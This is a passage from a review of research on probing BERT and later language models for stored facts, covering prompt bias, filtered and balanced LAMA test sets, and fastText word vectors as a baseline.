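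Tuning also makes the model miss some hard facts that it gave correctly before, and a better total score can hide these losses. OptiPrompt gets 56.9% of the hard "capital of" facts right, compared with 73.7% for the manual prompt, and 1.4% of the hard facts about musicians' instruments, compared with 7.5%. With the LPAQA prompts, BERT correctly places Snowdon in Europe and names Sony as the maker of the SNES-CD, a games console. With AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, it answers Antarctica and IBM, which are both among the most common answers for their relations.

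The percentages are averages over relations, which makes them easy to misread. Weighting OptiPrompt's 75.6% and 33.0% by the sizes of the subsets gives 46.2%, not its overall score of 48.6%. "Capital of" has a single easy fact, which counts as much in the easy average as the 791 easy facts about manufacturers. The manual prompt gets that fact right and OptiPrompt gets it wrong, which alone lowers OptiPrompt's easy average by 2.4 points. Converting the results for each relation back into numbers of facts shows that OptiPrompt gets roughly 4,200 more easy facts and roughly 2,000 more hard facts right than the manual prompts. About two thirds of its additional right answers could therefore have come from the training facts.

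Facts in the hard subset may still be guessable, as may those that Naive Bayes missed, and we cannot tell from the split how BERT reached any one answer. Zhong and colleagues give the example of Francis Hagerup, a Norwegian prime minister. For the place where Hagerup worked, BERT predicts London with the manual and LPAQA prompts, Copenhagen with AutoPrompt and Oslo with OptiPrompt. Oslo is right, and the fact is in the hard subset. Perhaps BERT had stored the fact and only OptiPrompt retrieved it. But a model that associated the name with Scandinavia, and had learned from the tuning to predict a large city, could easily reach Copenhagen or Oslo without having stored anything about Hagerup.

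### Removing the bias from tuned prompts

Jiang and colleagues had already noticed that BERT over-predicts common answers. They tried adding a score for how well each answer predicts the subject, which should penalise answers that fit any subject. The score improved accuracy by at most 0.3 points, and they left it out.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) later measured the bias directly in *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*. They hid the subject and computed the entropy of the ten answers the prompt still made most likely, which would be about 2.3 if all ten were equally likely. The entropy averaged 2.08 for manual prompts and 1.75 for P-tuning, which learns prompt vectors much as OptiPrompt does.

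Wang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of balancing the training facts, cutting each relation's two most common answers down to the frequency of the third. This raised P-tuning's entropy to 1.92 and lowered its accuracy slightly, from 49.4% to 48.8%. Prefix-tuning, another tuning method, lost five points. The researchers attribute the losses to the smaller amount of training data, but accuracy would also fall if a prompt could no longer rely on common answers.

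Their own method, MeCoD, keeps all the data and adds two terms to the loss. One rewards the prompt for giving plausible answers equal probability when the subject is hidden. The other moves the hidden state at the blank towards the embedding of the right answer and away from the embeddings of favoured wrong answers. Entropy rose to 2.14, above that of the manual prompts, and accuracy rose to 50.4%.

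In *UniArk*, Yang, He and colleagues (2024) used a more intuitive measure, the share of facts that BERT-large gets right when the subject is hidden. This share was 4.2% with manual prompts, 15.9% after P-tuning and 1.0% with MeCoD. The UniArk method gets 0.04%, but it trains small extra layers inside the model instead of a prompt, so the probe no longer tests an unchanged model.

These measures cover only a prompt's preference for certain answers when the subject is hidden. A prompt without that preference might still have learned from its training facts that people with French names speak French. MeCoD and UniArk train on the same kind of facts as earlier methods, so their accuracy is no easier to interpret as a count of stored facts. Tuning a random network with the same added losses would show how much these methods can still learn from the training facts.

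Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, corrected existing prompts without retraining them. They ran the model twice, once with the subject and once with a mask token in its place, and subtracted the second final-layer vector at the blank from the first:

corrected vector = V(prompt with subject) − V(prompt without subject)

The model then predicts an answer from the corrected vector. It can predict only answers from a set of suitable candidates, so the uncorrected scores for manual prompts are higher here than the usual 31.1%.

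| BERT-base on LAMA | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 37.1% | 32.4% |
| LPAQA | 38.1% | 31.0% |
| AutoPrompt | 43.9% | 33.4% |
| OptiPrompt | 49.7% | 34.1% |

With BERT-base, OptiPrompt's lead over the manual prompts shrinks from 12.6 points to 1.7. Xu and colleagues conclude that the better prompts' scores come mainly from prompt bias. The evidence for this is strong for BERT-base, but with BERT-large OptiPrompt keeps 6.4 points of its 13.7-point lead, so the conclusion does not fully apply to the larger model.

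The correction also recovers some correct answers. BERT-base gives "forward" as the position of the ice hockey player Tuukka Rask, but after the correction it correctly gives "goaltender". On WIKI-UNI, a test set in which all answers are equally common, the correction raises accuracy from 20.0% to 24.2% for the manual prompts and from 23.1% to 25.7% for OptiPrompt. Prompt bias can therefore raise a score by adding lucky guesses where the answer is common, or lower it by suppressing correct answers that are rare.

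The corrected scores don't measure how many facts are stored either, because subtracting the bias lowers the score of every favoured answer, including those that BERT had stored. Xu and colleagues found that up to about 90% of the answers lost through the correction were ones the prompt favoured. They interpret this as the removal of undeserved credit, but some of that credit may have been deserved. For example, if BERT has stored that a particular musician plays jazz, a correction against "jazz" can make it answer incorrectly.

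Recent methods for improving recall in large language models also raise the question of whether gains come from learning or recalling. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google users, and attributes such gains to better access to knowledge the model already had. On SimpleQA, a set of questions chosen to be difficult, accuracy fell from 5.4% to 4.7%. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, scored 0.68 on a shared task by giving a base model examples from the training data, compared with 0.57 for the chat version of the same model. A random network would be little use as a control for either result, because it could not produce a readable answer and its score of zero would be as uninformative as AutoPrompt's.

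## Test sets with the clues removed

Random networks show how much of LAMA a system can learn from training facts. Another approach is to delete the questions that a heuristic can answer and run the test again. In *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)*, the first version of their E-BERT paper, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) deleted questions whose answers could be guessed from clues in names. They called the reduced benchmark LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

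### Two filters for revealing names

The string match filter deletes every fact whose answer appears in the subject's name, as Apple does in "Apple Watch". It removes 4,749 of LAMA's T-REx facts, about one in seven. Most of these come from a few relations. The filter deletes 81% of the manufacturer facts ("Fiat Multipla"), 75% of the "named after" facts ("Christmas Island") and 73% of the facts that link a law or office to its territory ("Australian Senate").

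The person name filter looks for less obvious clues. It covers five T-REx relations: place of birth, place of death, nationality, native language and languages used. To decide whether the name Jean Marais gives away that the actor's native language was French, Poerner and colleagues gave BERT-base two prompts:

- "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___"
- "Marais is a common name in the following language: ___"

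If French is among BERT's top three answers to either prompt, they delete the fact, because BERT could have got it right from the name. Otherwise they keep the fact and accept a correct answer as evidence of factual knowledge. They deleted the fact about Tommy Nilsson because BERT ranked Swedish first for "Nilsson", even though Swedish was outside the top three for "Tommy". This filter removes another 2,183 facts, leaving about 27,100 of the original 34,000.

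Poerner and colleagues compared BERT with models that also receive information about entities. ERNIE and KnowBert combine the text with a vector for each entity. E-BERT replaces the name with such a vector, so it never receives the spelling, and a variant of E-BERT receives both the vector and the name. Averaging their results over the 41 relations gives these accuracies:

| Model | LAMA | LAMA-UHN |
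|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 30.7% | 21.3% |
| BERT-large | 32.1% | 24.2% |
| KnowBert | 33.2% | 26.0% |
| ERNIE | 32.0% | 26.2% |
| E-BERT, vector only | 30.5% | 29.8% |
| E-BERT, vector and name | 38.1% | 32.9% |

BERT-base scores about nine points lower on LAMA-UHN than on LAMA, and the string match filter accounts for four fifths of the loss. E-BERT loses less than one point when it receives only the vector, so the remaining facts are not much harder, at least for a model that cannot read the names. Adding the name to E-BERT's input raises its score by 7.6 points on LAMA but only 3.1 on LAMA-UHN, as one would expect if the filters had removed many of the useful names.

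The results for native language are the most informative. The scores and the number of facts imply that BERT-base gave the correct language for about 92% of the people whom the name filter removed and 46% of those it kept. The figures were about 87% and 84% for ERNIE, and about 74% and 72% for KnowBert. BERT did far better on people with revealing names, while the two models with entity vectors, ERNIE and KnowBert, did only slightly better on them.

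Part of this contrast comes from the filter's design, which used BERT-base's own associations to decide what to delete. The filter's prompts may also be biased. If BERT lists French for almost any name, the filter will remove French speakers regardless of their names, and BERT would get these people right by favouring French.

### Why the filtered score is not a clean estimate

Zhong and colleagues ran their comparison of prompts on both versions of the benchmark.

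| Method (BERT-base) | LAMA | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 22.0% | 23.8% |
| Manual prompts | 31.1% | 21.8% |
| LPAQA | 34.1% | 28.7% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 31.3% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 38.4% |

With manual prompts, BERT's average falls below the majority baseline, but BERT-base still gets 51.5% of capitals and 74.8% of the "capital of" facts right. As on the full benchmark, genres, religions and other relations with one dominant answer lower its average the most.

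OptiPrompt's 38.4% on LAMA-UHN does not show that its advantage comes from stored facts either. Its lead over the manual prompts hardly changes, from 17.5 points on LAMA to 16.6 on LAMA-UHN, because the filters remove clues in names but do not make the common answers less common. Xu and colleagues found that always giving the answer an OptiPrompt prompt favours when the subject is hidden scores 16.5% on LAMA and 17.6% on LAMA-UHN.

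The filters also leave some clues in names. They delete none of the 225 "member of" facts, since "FIFA" does not appear in "Ghana Football Association" and a football association is not a person. Naive Bayes got 59.6% of these facts right from names alone. The filters also keep 841 of the 856 facts about the original language of a film or TV show, although titles are often in that language.

The filters also delete facts that BERT may well have stored. A model can learn from its training text that Fiat makes the Fiat Multipla, even though the name also reveals it. In the earlier notation, filtering removes some of the stored facts, S, along with some of the lucky guesses, G.

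The people who remain are also unrepresentative, because the right answer isn't among BERT's top three associations with their names. A model that combined stored facts with clues from names would do worse on them than on people in general. The filtered score can be too high because some clues survive or too low because the filter removed facts the model knew, and we can't tell which error is larger.

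### WIKI-UNI and the pull of the prompt

*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* addresses the skew that the name filters leave in place. Its test set, WIKI-UNI, uses the same 41 relations as LAMA but makes every answer within a relation equally common. The researchers built it as follows:

1. For each relation, draw 50,000 random Wikidata facts with single-token answers, and drop those whose answers are not in the model's vocabulary.
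2. Count how often each answer occurs, and find the median count.
3. Delete every answer that occurs less often than the median.
4. For each remaining answer, keep a random sample of facts equal in number to the median.

Suppose five cities occur 2, 5, 10, 300 and 4,000 times as birthplaces. The median is 10, so the two rarest cities disappear and the other three keep ten facts each. The full set has about 70,000 facts. On average, the most common answer covers 1.7% of a relation's facts, compared with 22.0% in LAMA.

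BERT-large's accuracy with manual prompts fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI, but its answers stayed concentrated. Its five most frequent answers made up 57.9% of its output on LAMA and 52.2% on WIKI-UNI, even though the five most common correct answers cover only 7.8% of the facts in WIKI-UNI.

The loss of lucky guesses explains only part of the fall. LAMA's subjects all have Wikipedia pages, while WIKI-UNI draws on the whole of Wikidata, so its subjects are probably more obscure. When Jiang and colleagues gave each answer equal weight without changing the subjects, BERT-base's accuracy fell only from 31.1% to 22.8%. The comparison is rough because the models and the sets of answers differ, but it suggests that obscurity contributed to the larger fall on WIKI-UNI.

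Balancing the answers removes most of the advantage of tuned prompts, whereas filtering the names did not. Xu and colleagues tested BERT-base with its answers restricted to suitable candidates. OptiPrompt beat the manual prompts by about 12 points on both LAMA and LAMA-UHN, but by only 3 on WIKI-UNI.

The concentrated answers are a sign of prompt bias, which is easiest to see when the subject is hidden. Given "___ is affiliated with the ___ religion", BERT-base gives "Christian" a probability of about 90% for the second blank. It still answers "Christian" when the subject is "Albanians", although LAMA's answer is "Muslim".

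On WIKI-UNI, *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* found a correlation of more than 0.6 between BERT's answers with and without the subject in over half of the relations. This held for manual, LPAQA and AutoPrompt prompts. A perfect model would spread its answers evenly on this set, so the facts cannot explain the correlation. The paper calls this behavior "guided guessing", meaning that BERT in effect draws its answer from a distribution set by the prompt, and the subject only moderately influences the draw.

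The paper also found that prompts score higher when their subject-free distribution is closer to LAMA's distribution of answers. For the place where someone worked, "X used to work in ___" gets 11.0% right, while "X was born in ___" gets 40.3%. The birthplace prompt may do better partly because it is more likely to produce a city at all, but it can hardly be because it describes the relation better.

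The paper concludes from this that earlier results mainly reflect how well prompts fit the dataset, but that conclusion is too strong for manual prompts. Always giving the answer that the manual prompt favours scores 5.2% on LAMA, according to Xu and colleagues, while BERT-base scores 37.1% under the same conditions. The most favoured answer can therefore account for at most 5.2 of the 37.1 points, although other favoured answers may account for some of the rest.

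For each fact, Wang and colleagues compared the right answer's rank when the subject was shown and when it was hidden. The correlation between the two ranks was 0.26 for manual prompts, 0.38 for AutoPrompt and 0.43 for P-tuning. The prompt alone therefore explains only about 7% of the variation in rank for manual prompts and 19% for P-tuning. It largely determines which answers are common across a relation, but is much less predictive of where the right answer ranks for a particular subject.

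### Adding examples and context

People often give a language model a few solved examples before a question, which raises the same doubt as tuning a prompt. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* put ten other facts of the same relation, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", before each LAMA question and excluded any fact that contained the right answer. BERT-large's accuracy rose from 30.4% to 36.2%.

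To find out why, the researchers assigned each relation a type of answer, such as city or country, and ranked the right answer among candidates of that type only. If the examples improved recall, the right answer should have ranked higher. It ranked higher for 33% of the questions, lower for 31% and the same for the rest, so the examples had mostly taught BERT which type of answer to give.

This gain may be genuine. Citizenship, the relation whose template calls for an adjective, gained 43 points. If Norway was already BERT's top choice among countries, an example that makes BERT answer with a country reveals an association that the template had hidden. But the examples did not help BERT choose between Norway and Sweden.

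Adding a retrieved paragraph about the subject raised accuracy further, to 41.4%, mostly because BERT could take the answer from the paragraph. Accuracy rose from 34.8% to 64.1% when the paragraph contained the answer, and fell from 25.4% to 23.3% when it did not.

The researchers then masked the answer in the paragraph, and accuracy was still 35.7%. Most of the remaining gain came from questions where BERT could fill in the masked word given the rest of the paragraph. The paper calls this implicit answer leakage, a term that implies the paragraph supplied the answer. BERT might instead have recalled the fact, with the paragraph serving as a better prompt.

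### A random sample of Wikidata

Veseli and colleagues chose subjects differently. Their test set, WD-Known, is a random sample of 3.9 million Wikidata facts, with up to 100,000 subjects for each relation, whether or not they have a Wikipedia page. Because a knowledge base should contain few errors, they used a stricter measure than accuracy. They sorted BERT's answers by probability, accepted them from the top until precision dropped below 90%, and calculated the share of facts recovered.

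| Relation | LAMA | WD-Known |
|---|---|---|
| Native language | 68% | 61% |
| Languages spoken | 33% | 26% |
| Official language | 37% | 25% |
| Manufacturer | 86% | 3% |
| Capital of | 81% | 0.6% |
| Capital | 60% | 1% |
| Member of | 52% | 0.01% |

Veseli and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks led researchers to overestimate BERT's ability to complete a knowledge base. That conclusion is sound for knowledge base completion, but the drops in performance don't measure how much of BERT's success on LAMA was guesswork, because about 47% of the answers in WD-Known have more than one token and BERT cannot produce them with a single blank. When Veseli and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on part of the data and added up to 2,000 answers per relation to its vocabulary, the figure for manufacturers rose from 3% to 15%.

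Accuracy on WD-Known does not fall most for the relations that are easiest to guess. Capitals are among the hardest facts to predict from other facts, yet accuracy on them drops almost to zero, presumably because most of the places are obscure or their capitals have long names. Accuracy on native language, which people's names often reveal, barely drops. A random sample of subjects can therefore increase the share of right answers that come from names.

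Evidence for this comes from a study in which human judges checked BERT's predictions for facts missing from Wikidata, with 50 answers for each of seven relations. Only 8% of the people in the citizenship questions had an English Wikipedia article, but the judges accepted 90% of the answers. For native language, the figures were 16% and 82%. BERT's training text included Wikipedia, but because so few of these people had articles, the text probably didn't contain most of these facts. The researchers attribute the success to correlations between names and languages or countries. For manufacturers, 10% of the products had an article, and the judges accepted only 22% of the answers.

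The accepted answers include those the judges called "plausible", which make up 34 of the 82 points for native language and 38 of the 90 for citizenship. A judge who found no evidence about an obscure person may have relied on the name too. These predictions came from the best version of BERT for each relation, usually a fine-tuned one, so BERT could have learned some of the correlations from the fine-tuning facts.

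When the answer depends on a particular entity, BERT sometimes shows clear signs of recall. For example, it correctly named Cyanide as the developer of the game *Pro Cycling Manager 2015*, which can't be guessed from the title. Veseli and colleagues conclude that BERT both generalises and retrieves, but they could not determine how much it does of each.

### From a fall in accuracy to reliance on a clue

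Suppose a model scores lower after researchers delete the facts with revealing names from a test set. The drop shows that the model did better on facts where the clue was present, but not that it used the clue. People with typical French names might also be more famous, for example, so the model might have stored more facts about them.

The same problem arises in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Classifiers that see only the second sentence do better than chance, much as Naive Bayes does on LAMA from the subject's name. Many people took this to mean that models given both sentences ignore the first. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this by editing the first sentence to change the right answer while keeping the clue in the second. Models given both sentences often overrode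 the clue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later found that such models may still rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data.

A classifier meant to find clues can also miss some. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), a classifier given the second sentence and one noun from the first solved 15% of the "hard" examples, which a classifier given only the second sentence had failed to solve. A filtered set of facts may similarly contain clues that only show up in combination, such as a name together with a date.

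To show that BERT relies on names, researchers need cases where a person's name suggests the wrong answer, as with Daniel Ceccaldi, the French-speaking actor for whom BERT answered Italian. They could use the prompts behind the name filter to find which language BERT associates with each name, then count how often its wrong answers match that language. Comparing famous and obscure people with equally typical names would separate the effect of the name from that of fame.

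A more direct test is to substitute unfamiliar names, as *Toward a Gricean Retreat* does. If a model answers "French" as often for invented people with French names as for real ones, the real people's identities add nothing to its score. E-BERT nearly performs the reverse experiment by replacing a name's spelling with a vector that identifies the entity. But these vectors add information that BERT did not have, so E-BERT's success does not show what BERT had stored.

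BEAR's balanced answers do not rule out guessing from names. In an example from Kissling and colleagues, the model must decide whether Balach Marri died in Afghanistan or Iran, and the name may make one country seem more likely.

Large language models are good at using such clues. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) has a model recall famous people with similar names, and the right nationality is among its top three answers 88.5% of the time. Asking the model whether it knows the person does not solve the problem. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific individual for 14–20% of invented names.

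## Fixed word vectors that match BERT on factual queries

Naive Bayes and the prompts tuned on random networks had no information about the particular entity in the question. Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, tested a baseline that does, using fixed word vectors trained on Wikipedia. The vectors associate Paris with France, but the baseline has no information about whether a question concerns capitals, borders or birthplaces. Choosing from a list of possible answers, it gets 41.2% of LAMA right, compared with 39.6% for BERT-base with the same lists.

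The baseline uses static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that occur near it. "Paris" has the same vector in a sentence about France as in one about Paris, Texas, whereas BERT computes new vectors for every sentence.

### Typing and ranking

Answering "Paris is the capital of ___" takes two steps. *Typing* is recognizing that the answer is a country, and *ranking* is picking France from among the countries. BERT is often better at typing than at ranking. *BERT-kNN* (Kassner and Schütze, 2020) gives the example of Hans Gefors, who was born in Stockholm. BERT's three most probable birthplaces for him are Oslo, Copenhagen and Bergen, which are Scandinavian cities but wrong answers.

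Dufter and colleagues tested only ranking. For each relation, they collected every object that correctly answers some test question, 151 on average, and both methods had to choose from this set. They argue that ranking is the step that requires knowledge, and that restricting the candidates makes BERT less dependent on the template's wording. The restriction also makes the comparison possible, because static vectors provide no good way to determine what type of answer a question needs.

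Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, show that a probe can obscure what a model knows when the model predicts the wrong type of answer. Given "X was born in ___", the English BERT predicts cities, but mBERT, a version trained on 104 languages, predicts years. Years fit the sentence but cannot match the answer key. Grammar can also cause errors. French uses different words for "in" before Cyprus, Mexico and India, so no single French template suits all three. Restricting the model to a set of candidate answers rules out the years and reduces the errors due to grammar.

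### Choosing the nearest vector

The method has four steps:

1. Split the text of Wikipedia into tokens, using a vocabulary of a chosen size.
2. Train fastText, a program from Facebook that learns word vectors, on this text. It produces a vector of 300 numbers for each token.
3. Represent the subject and every candidate by the average of their token vectors.
4. Answer with the candidate whose vector points in the direction closest to the subject's.

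If a name x consists of the tokens t₁, …, tₖ, and e(t) is the vector for token t, the average is

ē(x) = (e(t₁) + … + e(tₖ)) / k

For a subject s and a candidate set C,

answer = the c in C with the highest cos(ē(s), ē(c))

where cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|). This cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and the question was who employed Steve Jobs. If "Steve" is (1, 1) and "Jobs" is (3, 1), their average is (2, 1).

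| Candidate | Vector | Cosine similarity to (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | (3, 1) | 7/√50 ≈ 0.99 |
| Microsoft | (1, 1) | 3/√10 ≈ 0.95 |
| IBM | (1, 2) | 4/5 = 0.80 |

The method picks Apple. The vectors here are invented, but fastText also picks Apple for this question in the real test, while BERT picks Microsoft.

The method doesn't use the word "employed". It would also answer Apple if asked which company Jobs founded, or which one forced him out. The relation matters only through the list of candidates, so two relations with the same list always get the same answer for a given subject. For example, if someone was born in Norway and is a citizen of Sweden, the method must get at least one of the two questions wrong when both use the same list of countries. LAMA's lists for similar relations overlap but aren't identical, so the answers can differ, but only if the best candidate on one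 list is missing from the other.

The method sometimes gives the subject itself as the answer, because every vector has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself. For example, it answers that Ukraine borders Ukraine, that Vienna is twinned with Vienna and that Malta has diplomatic relations with Malta. Removing the subject from the candidates would prevent these mistakes, so the method could probably score a little higher.

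### Results in English and nine other languages

Dufter and colleagues trained fastText with five vocabulary sizes. They tested it on LAMA and on LAMA-UHN, a version of LAMA that leaves out facts that can be guessed from names.

| Method | LAMA | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| BERT-base | 39.6% | 30.7% |
| fastText, 30,000 tokens | 16.4% | 5.8% |
| fastText, 120,000 tokens | 34.3% | 25.0% |
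| fastText, 250,000 tokens | 37.7% | 29.0% |
| fastText, 500,000 tokens | 39.9% | 31.8% |
| fastText, 1,000,000 tokens | 41.2% | 33.4% |

The 1.6-point lead is too small to show that fastText is better. It shrinks to 0.3 points with half the vocabulary. In Xu and colleagues' tests, which also restricted BERT to suitable candidates, switching from LAMA's templates to LPAQA's raised BERT-base's score by a full point. The similar scores still need explaining, because fastText has no information about the relation, yet it does about as well as BERT and 19 points better than always giving the most frequent answer.

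The lead grows to 2.7 points on LAMA-UHN, which Dufter and colleagues interpret as a sign that misleading clues in names affect fastText less. The evidence for this is weak, because facts were deleted from the dataset partly on the basis of BERT-base's guesses. The filtering was therefore bound to remove some facts that BERT in particular got right.

The difference is larger on less common answers. When Dufter and colleagues excluded facts whose answer is the most frequent one for the relation, BERT's score fell to 35.7% and fastText's rose to 42.5%. BERT also gives fewer distinct answers, averaging 85 per relation compared with 119 for fastText. A prompt can bias BERT towards an answer it gives often, such as "jazz", but fastText receives no prompt. fastText also tends to miss obvious answers. It gives Irish as the language of William James, Gothic as the language of *The Vampyre* and Hebrew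 as the original language of *The God Delusion*. All three answers should be English.

For nine other languages, Dufter and colleagues compared mBERT with fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia in the same language. These are the scores with the largest vocabulary:

| Language | Most frequent answer | mBERT | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21.9% | 17.2% | 31.7% |
| Finnish | 21.3% | 20.6% | 30.9% |
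| German | 22.3% | 31.5% | 32.5% |
| Hebrew | 22.9% | 17.5% | 33.7% |
| Japanese | 21.3% | 15.1% | 27.0% |
| Korean | 21.7% | 18.9% | 31.5% |
| Spanish | 21.6% | 33.6% | 36.6% |
| Thai | 23.7% | 13.5% | 31.8% |
| Turkish | 23.5% | 33.8% | 36.1% |

FastText beats mBERT in every language, but the widest gaps mostly reflect mBERT's poor performance. In six of the nine languages, mBERT does worse than always guessing the most frequent answer. Kassner and colleagues had already found that in 32 of 53 languages, mBERT scored less than 60% of its English score on the same facts. In German, Spanish and Turkish, where mBERT works well, fastText leads by one to three points, much as it does in English.

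### Why the vocabulary matters

With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, fastText scores 16.4%, which is below the majority baseline. It also scores below the baseline with the smallest vocabulary in all nine other languages. A small vocabulary splits an unusual name like "Wozniak" into fragments that also occur in many unrelated words, so the average of their vectors carries little information about Steve Wozniak. In a vocabulary of a million tokens, "Wozniak" can have its own vector, learned from the sentences that contain the name.

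The scores on LAMA-UHN support this explanation. With the smallest vocabulary, fastText falls from 16.4% to 5.8% when facts with revealing names are removed, so most of its correct answers must have come from facts like "Apple Watch", where the subject and the answer share a token. With the largest vocabulary, it still scores 33.4%.

FastText scores 26.9% with BERT's own vocabulary, which is higher than its score with a newly trained vocabulary of the same size, about 30,000 tokens. This is probably because Petroni and colleagues limited LAMA to answers that are single tokens for BERT, so each answer has its own vector in BERT's vocabulary. A newly trained vocabulary may split many of these answers into several tokens.

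Unlike Naive Bayes and a random network, FastText succeeds because it has memorised which names go together, and many of these associations count as stored facts. Its score is a reason to doubt that BERT's score reflects knowledge of *how* the entities are related, but it is not evidence that BERT lacks information about particular entities.

Some of fastText's right answers don't come from memory of the entity. The vocabulary contains single words and parts of words, so the vector for "Steve Jobs" is always an average of the vectors for "Steve" and "Jobs", and a person with two common names has no distinctive vector. By default, fastText also uses the letter sequences within a word, so words with similar spellings get similar vectors. When it correctly gives Telugu as the native language of Muppalaneni Shiva, it may be relying on other people with similar names.

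### Associations and relational facts

An association links two entities without specifying how they are related. A relational fact includes the relation. Someone who has only the association between Dante and Florence can pick Florence from a list of cities, but cannot say whether Dante was born there, died there or wrote about it. (He was born in Florence and died in Ravenna.)

FastText makes the mistakes one would expect from associations alone. It gives Nintendo as the owner of the Xbox, a rival to Nintendo's own consoles, and Microsoft as the owner of Lotus Software, which belonged to IBM. Some of BERT's mistakes, by contrast, suit the type of question but have little to do with the subject. For example, it gives Boeing as the owner of the Eiffel Tower and Aristotle as the source of the name GNU.

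Dufter and colleagues suggest that BERT answers LAMA's questions much as fastText does, by finding the entity of the right type that is most similar to the subject. Equal scores are weak evidence for this, since two methods can get the same number of questions right for different reasons. Another of their experiments counts against the simplest version of the idea. They gave BERT the names of subjects and candidates without any surrounding sentence, averaged the hidden states at each layer and looked for the nearest candidate. At every layer this did much worse than querying BERT with a template, so if BERT does rely on similarity, it needs the sentence.

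A later model provides better support. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) examined Pythia-2.8b, which has about 25 times as many parameters as BERT-base, as it completed prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured how much each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, raised the score of each possible next word. Some heads promote words associated with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Others promote countries in general, such as Italy and Spain, almost regardless of the subject. Italy scores highest because both kinds of head promote it. The heads that respond to the subject can also promote words irrelevant to the question. For example, one promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from.

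This is close to typing plus association, but the model has more structure than a single cosine similarity. Some heads specialise in one kind of association, such as sports, and others combine information from the subject and the relation. The prompts came from a small handwritten set and covered only facts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten. They don't show whether the model could tell the city where Dante was born from the city where he died, since both are associated with him.

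Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, devised tests that separate the two kinds of knowledge. They invented countries, their capitals, and the animals those capitals are famous for, and fine-tuned models on one of two kinds of text. The first kind stated each fact directly, in ten wordings like "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". The second gave several cities different colours and then gave the colour of Andoria's capital, so the right city appeared with Andoria no more often than the wrong ones.

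| LLaMA 3 8B after training on | Simple questions | Multiple choice | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statements | 100% | 58.2% | 38.8% |
| Indirect statements | 100% | 98.8% | 92.5% |

An example of a two-step question is "Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for?" The model trained on direct statements also gave the right city about the same probability after "is not" as after "is". It had linked the names without learning what the statement meant. Simple questions, the only kind in LAMA, could not reveal this. But fine-tuning on a few invented facts differs from pre-training, where the text states well-known facts in many forms, so these results do not show that pre-trained models typically store only associations.

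Researchers could test BERT using LAMA's data, which includes both birthplaces and places of death. They could select people who were born in one city and died in another, and give BERT the same list of cities for both questions. FastText could not answer both questions correctly for the same person. If BERT often did, it would have to be using information about the relation.

### What the comparison leaves out

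The candidate sets restricted fastText to answers of the right type. Ordinary use provides no such list, but BERT can usually infer the type without one. Dufter and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may therefore still be the better model for the whole task.

BERT can also represent a long or unfamiliar name by combining tokens from a small vocabulary. When both methods used the same vocabulary, fastText's accuracy fell as the subject's name split into more tokens, while BERT's stayed about the same. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an earlier study's example of a language model combining the tokens of a name, "Diana, Princess of Wales". The model's first layers represented only Wales, the country. By the fifth layer it represented a princess of Wales, and by the sixth, Diana herself.

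FastText stores a separate vector for every token, so it doesn't have to compose names from pieces as BERT does. A million vectors of 300 numbers each make 300 million parameters, compared with 110 million for BERT-base, but training them took only about 0.3% as much energy. Dufter and colleagues conclude that adding vectors is a more efficient way to store knowledge than training a network to combine the pieces.

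Cheng and colleagues tested this idea by adding a table of vectors for short token sequences to a 27-billion-parameter language model. When they switched the table off, the model kept only 29–44% of its performance on factual benchmarks but 81–93% on reading comprehension. The model evidently relied on the table for facts, although they caution that removing a component after training can also disrupt a model in other ways.

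A model that relies on a table doesn't necessarily know more. A model with the table scored 50.7% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, and a model of the same size without it scored 48.8%. Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, found a similar pattern in much smaller models trained on old Polish texts. The largest model with tables scored 24.0% on a factual quiz with candidate lists, and 6.7% when its tables were set to zero. A model of the same size trained without tables scored 23.3%. The tables clearly helped at only one of five model sizes. A network can apparently store facts in a table if it has one, but it can store nearly as many without one.

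FastText's tie with BERT-base also doesn't show how fastText would compare with later models. On the BEAR benchmark, which also tests ranking because it supplies the candidates, Llama-2-13B scores more than three times as high as BERT-base. Later models may also depend less on a particular phrase. Wiland and colleagues report that BERT-base's accuracy on capitals falls by about 80% when the template uses "has its governmental seat in", while Llama 2's does not fall. They did not test static vectors, so BEAR's results don't show how much of the improvement comes from better associations and how much from knowledge of relations. Static vectors remain useful as a control for newer models, and *World Properties without World Models* (2026) applies them to published claims about what such models represent.

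## Fixed word vectors compared with probes for places and dates

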